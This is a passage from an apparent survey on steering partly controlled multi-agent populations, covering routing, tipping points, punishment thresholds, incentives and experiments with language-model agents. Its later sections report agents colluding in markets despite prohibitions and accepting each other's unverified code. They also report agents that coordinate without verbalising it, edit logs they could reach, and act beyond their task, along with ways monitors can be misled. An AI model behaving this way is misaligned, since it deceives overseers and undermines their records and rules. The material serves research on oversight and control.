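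When signaling every agent separately would be too much work, the overseer can send one signal to each cluster of agents. *Clustered Control of Transition-Independent MDPs* (Fiscko, Kar and Sinopoli, 2023) models a central planner that does this. Each signal changes how likely the agents in a cluster are to choose each action, as a recommendation in an app might. The planner's goal may differ completely from the agents' goals.

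With ten clusters and three possible signals for each, the planner has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations to consider at every state of the system. Fiscko and colleagues' method improves the signal for one cluster at a time while keeping the others fixed, so each step compares only three options. This resembles the local search that agents use. The method finds the planner's best policy if the planner's reward is a sum of separate rewards from each cluster, and it can come close in other cases.

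The method relies on agents continuing to respond to the planner's signals in the same way. Fiscko and colleagues assume that agents have finished learning before the planner starts, so the agents never learn to anticipate its signals. Another firm's agents might well learn that the recommendation to take the slow corridor benefits someone else and start ignoring it.

### Leading by allocation

Controlled agents can also help by occupying some places and leaving others free. In the earlier two-route example, a hundred self-interested agents crowd onto the narrow route B, for a total delay of 100, while the best split gives 75. Suppose the overseer puts 20 of them on route A. The other 80 stay on B because the delay there is now 0.80 each, compared with 1 on A. The total is 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.80 = 84, so directing 20% of the agents achieves 64% of the possible reduction.

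| Agents the overseer puts on A | Total cost | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 91 | 36% |
| 20 | 84 | 64% |
| 30 | 79 | 84% |
| 40 | 76 | 96% |
| 50 | 75 | 100% |

The first few agents to leave B help the most because they leave when it is most crowded. The benefit goes entirely to the agents that the overseer does not control. Their travel time falls from 1 to 0.80, while the controlled agents' travel time stays at 1. A company that owned the 20 robots would therefore speed up its competitors' deliveries but not its own, so it would need another reason to reroute them, such as owning the building.

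The plan also works only if the overseer commits to it, because each of its 20 agents would do better on B and would switch if free to. Economists call a situation in which one party commits first and the others respond a Stackelberg game.

In other cases, controlling 20% of the agents does not reduce the total delay. Suppose route B is narrower, so that each agent's delay there is n/50 when n agents use it. Self-interested agents now fill B until about 50 are on it, the rest take A, and the total is again about 100. The best split puts 25 on B, for a total of 87.5. If the overseer puts 20 agents on A, the other 80 still fill B up to about 50, so the total doesn't change. As long as some uncontrolled agents are using A, one of them will take any place a controlled agent leaves on B. The overseer therefore has to direct more than half the agents before the total falls. Directing 60 lowers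 it to 92, and directing 75 reaches the optimum.

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proved in 2001 that an overseer who controls a share α of the traffic can always keep the total delay to at most 1/α times the lowest possible. His strategy, called "largest latency first", calculates the split of traffic with the lowest total delay, then sends the controlled agents to the routes that are slowest in that split, filling each route to its planned number before moving on to the next. If the delay on every route rises in a straight line with traffic, the limit falls to 4/(3 + α) times the lowest possible.

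With α = 0.2, these limits are 5 and 1.25. The original two-route example has a ratio of 84/75, or 1.12, which is below the second limit. The example with the narrower route meets that limit exactly. With half the agents under control, the total is still 100, and the ratio is 100/87.5, which equals 4/3.5, or about 1.14. No strategy could therefore guarantee a lower ratio at that share for every set of straight-line delays.

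These guarantees apply to parallel routes with the same start and end. Delays must not fall as traffic grows, and each agent must be too small to noticeably affect them alone. The overseer must know how delay depends on traffic, and the uncontrolled agents must settle into an equilibrium after the overseer commits to a strategy. Vincenzo Bonifaci, Tobias Harks and Guido Schäfer later showed that the guarantee does not extend to networks in general. They constructed networks in which the loss grows with network size whatever strategy the overseer uses.

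### Committed minorities

In the averaging model, each additional controlled agent moves the others a little further. Conventions can change much more abruptly. If agents need to use the same message format, a compromise between two formats is useless, and each agent has good reason to use whatever most of its partners use. A committed minority is a group of agents that always uses an alternative. It may have very little effect until it reaches a certain share of all agents, and then overturn the whole convention once it is just above that share.

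A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose everyone starts with the old format, and each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses the format that most of them used. A share p of the population is committed to the new one. When a share y of all agents uses the new format, the chance that at least three of five random partners used it is

f(y) = 10y³(1 − y)² + 5y⁴(1 − y) + y⁵.

The population settles where y = p + (1 − p)f(y).

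| Committed agents | Agents that end up using the new format |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 17% | 100% |

The tipping point is about 16.5%. Below it, nearly all ordinary agents still mostly meet partners who use the old format. Above it, each agent that switches makes others more likely to switch, until everyone has. If agents remember only three partners, the tipping point falls to about 11%, because a short run of chance meetings is enough to make an agent switch.

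In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) looked for tipping points among language-model agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents independently picked a name, usually a single letter, from a list. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents could see the results of their last few interactions, but their instructions did not mention a larger population. In groups of 24 with ten names to choose from, a single name still took over, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

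The researchers then limited the choice to two names, Q and M, and started groups in which everyone remembered using the same one. They added agents that always used the other name and looked for the smallest number that could overturn the convention. When groups started without any memory, those of each model settled on M more often than Q.

| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
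|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (20.8%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (66.7%) | 11 (45.8%) |

The shares range from zero to two thirds, which is a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Some of the difference between models may come from the set-up. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, while the others remembered five, and in the simple model a shorter memory lowers the tipping point. For the other three models, the committed agents also had only 30 rounds to succeed, so a smaller group might have been enough with more time.

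Testing single agents would not have revealed which name was harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 agents without memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split, yet all 40 of their groups settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had failed twice, playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. When the two failures came in the opposite order, it chose Q next in only 45.1%. Such differences accumulated as agents met one another. An overseer that wants to know how firmly a group will hold to a convention therefore has to test the group.

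Estimates from research on people also vary. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical models with tipping points between 10% and 40%, a controlled experiment that found one at about 25%, and observational work in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off changes in language or society.

The experiment used models that are now old and names that meant nothing to the agents, and the agents in each group all ran on the same model. A rule that is a burden to follow, such as taking the time to return a tool, would probably need more committed agents than a switch from one letter to another. Somebody other than the overseer may also control committed agents. If one agent can tip a group towards the overseer's convention, one hostile agent may be able to tip it away just as easily.

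### One car among twenty

Road traffic offers a physical test of how much a few controlled agents can influence the rest. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards until cars stop for no visible reason. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues tried to remove such waves by controlling a single car.

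The researchers put 21 cars, or 22 in one run, on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Traffic waves appeared in every run. After at least 45 seconds of unsteady traffic, one car began to drive at a steady speed close to the average, slowing only when safety required it. Such a car covers the same distance in the same time as one that keeps speeding up and braking, but the driver behind it has much less braking to copy and exaggerate.

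In run A, software drove the car at a speed that an observer outside the ring supplied. In run B, a trained person followed a similar rule. In run C, software estimated the right speed from the car's recent speeds. The table compares traffic during the wave with traffic during the best period under control.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
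| Fuel used per kilometre | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The result fits the theory of driver nodes. Each car responds to the one ahead, so the cars form a closed chain, and the matching rule gives one driver node for a chain. The task was also much easier than full control, because Stern and colleagues only needed all the cars to stop varying their speed and did not need to choose a speed for each one. One signal can do that when every driver has to follow, and here even drivers who wanted to go faster had to follow because nobody could overtake.

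One car in 21 was controlled throughout run A, but the effect depended heavily on the speed the researchers chose. At 7.5 metres per second, the standard deviation of speed fell from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second. At 8.0, the controlled car was faster than the traffic and had to brake, so a wave came back and the standard deviation rose to 1.56. When the researchers went back to 7.5, the wave faded again.

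The evidence that driving became smoother is stronger than the evidence that more cars got through. After a person took over the controlled car at the end of run A, hard braking increased more than ninefold, but the ring carried 2,133 cars an hour, slightly more than the 2,085 in the best period under control. In run C, the ring carried 2,160 cars an hour before the wave appeared and only 1,711 with the controller on. Each was also a single short run, and the table uses the best controlled period from each.

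Drivers on an open motorway can escape the controlled car's influence. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour for five days. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles at the test site record more than 150,000 vehicles a day (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in one part of the trial, a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced both speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles.

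This is encouraging, because drivers could change lanes to avoid the controlled car. Stern and colleagues had warned that lane changes can start new waves, and that leaving a large gap in front of a controlled car encourages other drivers to cut in. But one car's effect on nearby traffic does not establish how much fuel a whole motorway would save. The project's report, *CIRCLES*, says the project aims to considerably reduce fuel use for all vehicles in traffic. CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)* says that smoother traffic could save 10% of energy or more, but this is a potential saving that was not measured in the trial.

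The trial also shows that "the share under control" is ambiguous on an open road. The hundred controlled cars were less than 0.07% of the vehicles that the cameras record in a day. They made up a larger share of the traffic on the road at the same time, and a still larger share of the cars directly behind a controlled car. Drivers respond to the cars near them, so the daily share is a poor measure of the controlled cars' influence.

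### Why there is no single critical share

The same ambiguity arises in any group whose members do not all see one another. Suppose the hundred agents of the averaging model, with k = 0.1, form two separate groups of 50, and the overseer controls 20 of them. If it places ten in each group, all the uncontrolled agents settle at one third. If it places all 20 in one group, the others there settle at 0.2, but the 50 agents in the second group stay at 1. The average over all uncontrolled agents is then 0.70, more than twice as far from the overseer's target as with the even split, although the overseer controls the same share of agents.

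The required share also depends on what the overseer wants to achieve. Controlling 5% of the cars was enough to smooth traffic on a ring, but holding each car at a different speed would require controlling far more of them. The uncontrolled agents' interests also affect the required share. A strong private goal raises the share needed to move an average, while in the routing example the share depends on how many self-interested agents are waiting to take a free place. When controlled agents punish rule-breakers, the share depends on the payoffs.

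An overseer therefore has to measure how its own group responds, and small trials can mislead it. In the model where agents remember five partners, raising the committed share from 5% to 10% and then 15% raises the share of the population using the new format from 5% to 11% and then 20%. Most of those users are the committed agents. An overseer that saw these results might reasonably conclude that adding more agents was a waste of money and stop at 15%, when 17% would have converted everyone.

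## Rules, rewards and penalties for uncontrolled agents

Controlled agents can respond to what uncontrolled agents do, so that an agent loses more than it gains by breaking a rule. The warehouse owner cannot reprogram the visiting robot that leaves tools lying about, but the owner's robots can treat it differently from the ones that comply. Brafman and Tennenholtz studied two versions of this idea. In one, the uncontrolled agents understand the game and choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. In the other, they start out ignorant of the game and learn from the payoffs they receive.

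### Punishing a breach

Brafman and Tennenholtz call a rule such as returning every tool a social law, a limit on agents' choices that lets the group do better. In their model, pairs of agents meet at random and play the same game repeatedly. Some agents simply obey the law, while others, called punishers, obey it until they see or hear of a breach and then try to minimise the offender's payoff. The designer builds this response into the punishers permanently and makes it known to everyone. If the threat is strong enough, no agent that maximises its payoff will break the law, so the punishers never have to carry it out.

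In the warehouse game, two agents that both obey score 2 each. An agent that breaks the law against an obedient one scores 10, a gain of 8. A punisher responds by breaking the law too, which leaves the offender with −5, a loss of 7 compared with obeying. If a share s of the agents it meets are punishers, the offender scores on average

10(1 − s) − 5s = 10 − 15s.

This is below 2 only if s is more than 8/15, or about 53%. Brafman and Tennenholtz state the same threshold as more than eight punishers for every seven agents that merely obey. An owner relying on this punishment alone would need to control over half the robots a visitor meets.

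The general condition has the same form. Let b be the most an agent can score by breaking the law against an obedient partner, e its score when both obey, and m the lowest score to which a punisher can hold it. In a game that looks the same to both players, breaking the law does not pay if

(1 − s)b + sm < e, which means s > (b − e)/(b − m).

If the players have different roles, Brafman and Tennenholtz average the payoffs over the roles.

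To find m, they replace the original game with a zero-sum game in which the punisher's payoff is the negative of the offender's. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest payoff a punisher can impose in such a game equals the highest payoff the offender can guarantee itself. The punisher's equilibrium strategy in the zero-sum game is therefore the harshest punishment available in the original game.

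That strategy may involve chance. Suppose a visiting robot can use a short aisle, worth 6 to it, or a long one, worth 3, and a punisher can block either one. If the punisher always blocks the short aisle, the visitor takes the long one and gets 3. If the punisher instead blocks the short aisle with probability 2/3 and the long aisle otherwise, the visitor averages 2 whichever aisle it chooses.

Harsher penalties reduce the number of punishers needed. If a punisher could impose a loss of 72 instead of 7, perhaps by having the visitor banned from the building for a while, the required share of punishers would fall to 8/(8 + 72), or 10%. Missed breaches raise the required share. If punishers notice a breach with probability d, and an unnoticed breach brings its full gain, the required share in the original game is 8/(15d). At d = 0.5 that is 16/15, so even a population made up entirely of punishers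 would not be enough. This table gives the required share for several penalties.

| Loss when punished | All breaches noticed | 75% noticed | 50% noticed | 25% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 53% | 71% | impossible | impossible |
| 20 | 29% | 38% | 57% | impossible |
| 72 | 10% | 13% | 20% | 40% |

An overseer can also choose a law that is less tempting to break. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a variant in which two obedient agents score 0 each and the other payoffs stay the same. One law tells both agents to hold back. Another gives one agent the right of way, so that it scores 10 and the other −10. If agents take each role equally often, both laws give an average payoff of 0. Each agent could gain 10 by breaking the first law. Under the second, the favoured agent already has the best possible score, and the other could only improve from −10 to −5. By the condition above, punishers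 must make up more than two thirds of the agents met under the first law, but only more than one third under the second.

These results depend on robots meeting at random. A robot that can choose its partners will avoid the punishers, and the average share of punishers in the building will then be a poor guide to its risk of punishment. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that offenders act alone and that the punishers' machinery does not fail. A punisher that mistakes a broken-down robot for an offender would penalise an agent that had tried to comply.

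### Teaching a learner

A threat has no effect on an agent that does not know about it. In their other study, Brafman and Tennenholtz pair a controlled agent, the teacher, with an uncontrolled student that does not know the game's payoffs. The teacher cannot give instructions, so it can influence the student only through its own actions in the game, which partly determine the student's payoffs.

If the desired action gives the student a higher payoff only when the teacher makes a particular choice, the teacher can easily teach it by always making that choice. Teaching is hopeless if even the worst payoff from the undesired action is higher than the best payoff from the desired one. The prisoner's dilemma lies between these cases. In the version used for the simulations, the student scored as follows.

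| Student's action | Teacher cooperates | Teacher defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | −13 |
| Defect | 13 | −6 |

One of their students, the "blind" learner, keeps a single estimate q of how well each action pays. After taking an action and receiving a payoff R, it updates that action's estimate:

new q = 0.9 × old q + 0.1 × R

The agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but a setting called temperature determines how often it tries the other. It doesn't see what the teacher did or remember its own earlier actions.

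The teacher's task is a Markov decision process, a problem in which each choice affects both the immediate reward and the situation for the next choice. Here, that situation is the student's pair of estimates. The teacher acts, the student acts based on its estimates and some chance, and the resulting payoff changes the estimates. The teacher's reward is the probability that the student cooperates, with early rounds counting slightly more than late ones. Solving this problem gives the best teaching policy and an upper limit on how much any agent could influence that student, so influence can be measured as a property of the learning rule.

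Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the blind learner's possible estimates into about 40,000 states and computed a nearly optimal teaching policy in 12 hours on a workstation of the time. The learner then cooperated almost always at low temperatures, but at high temperatures it acted too randomly for any teacher to steer well. When two blind learners played each other, cooperation reached at most about 80%.

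A teacher that cannot see the student's estimates needs a simpler method, such as tit-for-tat, in which it copies whatever the student did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat did badly with the blind learner because the consequence arrives one round late. A student that switches from cooperating to defecting scores 13, because the teacher is still cooperating. When it switches back, it scores −13, because the teacher is still defecting. The student is therefore rewarded for starting to defect and punished for returning to cooperation, and it cannot connect the later punishment with the earlier defection.

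The other student, a standard Q-learner, remembers both agents' last actions and takes future payoffs into account. It keeps eight estimates, two for each of the four possible last rounds, so the teacher's problem grows from about 40,000 states to about 10¹⁸. Even if computing time had grown only in proportion, the same workstation would have needed more than 30 billion years. But with this student, tit-for-tat brought cooperation close to 100% at temperatures above 3, because the learner could associate defecting with the punishment in the next round. The method needed a student that experimented. At very low temperatures, a second Q-learner taught better than tit-for-tat did. Giving the student a longer memory slowed its learning.

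Brafman and Tennenholtz also derived a rule of thumb for when tit-for-tat will succeed. Let a and b be the student's payoffs for cooperating when the teacher cooperates and defects, c and d its payoffs for defecting in the same two cases, and γ the weight it gives to the next round. They then calculate

DIF = a + b + γ(a + c) − [c + d + γ(b + d)].

DIF compares the two actions over two rounds for a student that is as likely to cooperate as to defect. For the payoffs in the table and γ = 0.9, DIF is 17.7 − (−10.1) = 27.8. When DIF was negative, students' cooperation rates in the simulations were nearly always below 20%. When it was above 8, most were above 65%. Values between 0 and 8 were a poor predictor of how often students cooperated.

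The formula also shows why the two students differ. For an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0), the same payoffs give a DIF of −10. The warehouse payoffs give −13 at γ = 0 and 11.3 at γ = 0.9, so an owner could hope to teach a far-sighted visitor this way but not a short-sighted one. A learner's memory and the weight it gives to future rewards can matter more to an overseer than how simple the learner is.

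Teaching can also reduce the team's performance, a loss the overseer wants to limit. In a last example, two agents push a block for 10,000 rounds, and each prefers that the other do the hard pushing. A teacher that always pushes gently trains a blind learner to push hard, but the two can then make at most 10,000 hard pushes out of a possible 20,000. Two learners left to themselves made 7,618. The best teacher pushed gently only until the student had learned to push hard, then pushed hard too. This produced far more hard pushes than either of the other arrangements. Results changed sharply around the best moment for the teacher to switch.

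### Planners that learn what to pay

Punishers and teachers can only use the payoffs already in the game. An overseer that runs a platform may be able to add its own, such as a fee, a discount or a better place in a queue. Zhu and Başar treat the design of such incentives as a form of Stackelberg game, in which the designer moves first. The right incentives are hard to find because the designer doesn't know in advance how the agents will react.

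Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, let a program learn them. Their planning agent watches two learners play, then adds a reward or penalty to each one's payoff. Its aim is to raise V, the learners' total payoff from the game itself. An ordinary learning method would struggle with this, because an extra reward does not change V in the round in which the planner pays it. It changes what the learners will do later. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead:

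V after the step ≈ V now + the sum over learners of (change in the learner's policy × effect of that change on V)

The planner can influence how each learner's policy changes. It raises the rewards that push a learner towards behaviour that benefits the group, and lowers those that push the learner away from it.

They tested this on three games that give agents different reasons to defect. "Greed" is the extra payoff from exploiting a partner that cooperates, and "fear" is the loss from cooperating with a partner that defects. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, Chicken only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear. The table shows how likely the learners were to cooperate with each other after 4,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs, and after another 4,000 rounds without the planner.

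| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt. Once both agents cooperate there, neither gains by defecting, so the planner only has to get them to that point. The two agents stuck with an outdated message format are in a similar position, since a temporary subsidy could move both to the new format and neither would want to switch back. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents again gain by defecting as soon as the payments end, so an overseer that wants visitors to return tools would have to keep its incentives in place indefinitely.

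Incentives need not be expensive to maintain. If an agent cooperates 25% of the time, as the learners did at the start, paying 1 for each cooperative action costs an average of 0.25 per round, while a penalty of 1 for each defection costs 0.75. If the agent cooperates 99% of the time, the reward costs 0.99 and the penalty only 0.01. Baumann and colleagues included a cost for both rewards and penalties in the planner's objective, and the planner learned, without being instructed to, to start by rewarding cooperation and later rely mainly on the threat of penalties for defection. Its payments in the prisoner's dilemma therefore shrank towards zero.

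The planner's success depended on good information. When it had to estimate the effects of its payments from sampled games, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98.7% to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Even this version had access to the learners' internal settings, which another firm would be unlikely to reveal. Baumann and colleagues describe a way to infer these settings from observed actions but leave testing it to later work.

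A planner without a budget can only move payoffs from one agent to another. With that restriction, cooperation stayed at 98.9% in Chicken but fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. The spread of the Stag Hunt results is consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures. In Stag Hunt, the planner needs to make mutual defection worse for both agents, which redistribution cannot do.

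### Fines in a simulated market

In several experiments, language-model agents have drifted into collusion without anyone asking them to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules and fines could prevent this in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products, and each tried to maximise its own long-run profit. They could not talk to each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes from round to round.

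Such firms can raise profits by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were, compared with what independent competition would produce. They then scored each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

Every pair of models played under three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a ban on collusion and market division and a warning that authorities might monitor its decisions. The third added enforcement. An ordinary program with fixed thresholds checked the public market data for signs of coordination. A second program imposed sanctions from a published list, starting with a warning and followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend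 persistent offenders from the market for several rounds. Firms could earn relief by competing again. Every round, each agent received a notice with its status, its penalties and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the gain from colluding, p the probability that evidence of it leads to a sanction, and S the expected loss from the sanction. If a sanction follows only a quarter of the time, it must cost four times the gain. Brafman and Tennenholtz's threshold is a special case. An offender there gains 8, meets a punisher with probability 8/15, and then scores 15 less than if it had met an obedient agent.

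Each regime had 90 runs, spread over three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

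Sanctions lowered the collusion score for all six pairs, but the prohibition had no consistent effect. Under the prohibition, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini agents. Other work also suggests that instructions alone are a weak safeguard against collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that pricing agents using DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when instructed not to.

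The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one action against a firm, whereas in Brafman and Tennenholtz's theory a good threat never has to be carried out. The agents seem to have learned from being warned and fined. They did not work out from the published rules that collusion would be unprofitable. The fines themselves also account for some of the fall in profit.

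The experiment does not establish what made the firms adjust. The notices told them to diversify and avoid dividing the market, which is the behaviour the collusion score measures. No regime had the notices without the fines, or fines without an explanation, so clear and repeated feedback may account for much of the effect. The researchers had also tuned the size of the fines and other settings in the same market, although they fixed these settings before collecting the final results.

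Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that a market with two firms is narrow, and that agents might learn to meet the thresholds without really competing. For example, to earn relief, firms had to lower a measure of concentration to 0.65. Two firms that split each product's sales 77 to 23 would meet that limit, though the monitor also checked specialisation separately.

### Whether payoffs steer language-model agents

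Both of Brafman and Tennenholtz's studies assume a stable link between payoffs and behaviour: an agent either calculates or gradually learns which actions bring higher payoffs. A language-model agent may do neither, because it reads its payoff as a number in a text, next to its owner's instructions and its own notes. A small change in the wording may affect its behaviour more than a large change in the number. If so, a threshold such as 8/15 is of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

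*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Garra tested two prompts, both of which told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The cautious prompt told them to avoid actions that undermine profitability, while the exploratory one suggested trying risky or aggressive options and noted that lower prices usually sell more. The results below give the agents' final prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

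| Intervention | Cautious prompt | Exploratory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The hidden penalty grew with the size and persistence of the overcharge. Agents saw only that their profits were lower, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had recognised a regulator. Under the cautious prompt, prices still ended close to the competitive level, which suggests that such agents can respond to payoffs alone. However, switching to the exploratory prompt lowered the index by more than the penalty did (0.74 against 0.49), and under partial control the other firm writes that prompt.

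The third seller is the simplest kind of controlled agent because it doesn't react to anything. It chose prices at random around the old competitive level and had the largest effect. But it also took customers from the other two, so ordinary competition explains some of the fall. Garra also measured these results against a lower competitive price. He used one model and seven runs for each combination, and he calls his findings exploratory.

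A penalty without an explanation had much less effect in an experiment described in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026). Pairs of agents checked each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving a complete log, but the logs were far too long for the channel between them, so obeying the rule meant rejecting everything. The agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, which usually favoured accepting, and many pairs came to accept each other's work without the log. Cahyono saved the pairs' histories at that point and continued each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted.

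| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model. A message that named the violation was clearly effective only for GPT-6-Luna. Cahyono's agents kept up the rewarded behaviour after the reward ended, whereas Baumann and colleagues' learners went back to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma once the payments stopped. The behaviour had apparently become a convention among Cahyono's agents, and their memory of earlier rounds sustained it.

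Differences in experimental design may explain some of the disagreement with Garra. His agents had 300 rounds to notice what lowered their profits, while the penalty in Cahyono's experiment was weak and lasted only four rounds. Suppose a partner's work is correct 90% of the time and a wrong verdict earns nothing. With the penalty, accepting earns an average of −1 point and rejecting earns 1, so an agent that keeps colluding loses only 2 points a round. A payoff maximiser would still stop, but a learner could easily miss such a small difference in four noisy rounds. A larger penalty over a longer period would better test whether these agents ignore payoffs.

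Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one that had no memory of the collusion. After the reward ended, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, but their partners still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of verdicts for the three models, in table order. A partner that followed the rules therefore reduced this behavior in two models but did not end it. When the reward continued, the newcomers often learned to collude. An overseer that replaces an offender but leaves the incentive in place may have to replace the newcomer too.

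The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted through the channel, and planted faulty work. Even without a penalty, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An overseer should check whether agents can obey the rule and still do their work before it calculates how many punishers it needs.

Language models may also be unreliable punishers. Earlier research reviewed in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found that they rarely forgive in repeated games and punish less when they reason before acting. Brafman and Tennenholtz's threat requires a punisher that everyone can predict, and an ordinary program, like the one in the Cournot experiment, is easier to predict. Penalties can also take forms other than points or money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026)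 lists exclusion from the network as a possible sanction, with longer exclusions for repeated violations. Exclusion limits what an agent can do even if the agent learns nothing from it.

Penalties can also work through the agent's principal. In the warehouse, the visiting robot broke the rule because its designer chose to. If the firm loses access to the building because of the robot's breaches, the designer has a reason to reprogram the robot, even if the robot itself doesn't respond to payoffs. None of these experiments tested this, because the simulated agents had no firm to rewrite their prompts or replace them after a fine. Penalizing the principal would probably work more slowly than a penalty the agent responds to directly, and the overseer would have to know whose agent had broken the rule.

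## What an overseer can see

Penalties and rewards work only if the overseer notices what agents do. In the warehouse game, even a population of only punishers could not deter a rule-breaker if the punishers noticed only half the breaches. Software agents usually leave plenty of records. In the Hugging Face incident, a single agent's record often ran to many millions of tokens. The overseer has to find the few entries that matter, and it may never receive the records of agents that belong to other people.

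### Five kinds of evidence

An overseer may be able to examine agents' actions, their messages, the reasoning they write before acting, the outcomes of their work, and their activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | If another firm owns the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Files changed, payments made, doors opened | Each action may look harmless alone | Visible where the agent uses the overseer's systems |
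| Messages | Assignments, plans and claims | Agents may use an unknown channel | Visible if they pass through the overseer's channel |
| Stated reasoning | Why an agent chose an action | It may leave out the real reason | Usually hidden |
| Activations | Patterns that accompany deception or collusion | A detector may fail in new situations | Hidden unless the owner gives access |
| Outcomes | Whether the work succeeded | They arrive late and can look normal | Visible where they affect the overseer |

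An overseer can learn a lot from agents' stated reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents wrote plainly that the attack was outside their task. But agents can also coordinate without writing about it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, report that agents in one simulated environment put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes of collusion. Good outcomes don't guarantee that every agent is working for the team, either. In *Colosseum*'s hospital task, some agents pursued their own interests while the team's total stayed normal.

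How far an overseer can trust a record also depends on who keeps it. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident edited log files they could reach, but this did not change the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read, because OpenAI had recorded those separately. For another firm's agents, the overseer's most dependable record is probably the log of its own server or door, because neither the agent nor the agent's owner writes it.

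### From a log entry to a decision

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard made of four components that reads every message and action in a multi-agent system and allows or blocks each one. The paper explains the guard with a case similar to an agent trying to publish a file that contains an API key, a password that one program uses to access another.

Before the agents start work, a language model translates the operator's written policy into logical rules, which a person can correct. "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes

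not (sensitive_info and publish_content).

The agent's request then produces a log entry with the command and the content. A component called the state tracker uses a small language model to decide which facts are now true. To save time, it checks only the facts that seem relevant to the entry and those the rules link to the command. Here it marks both facts in the rule as true. The policy verifier finds that the rule is broken and passes the two facts on as the reason.

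Meanwhile, a threat watcher keeps a running risk score for each agent:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × risk of the latest event

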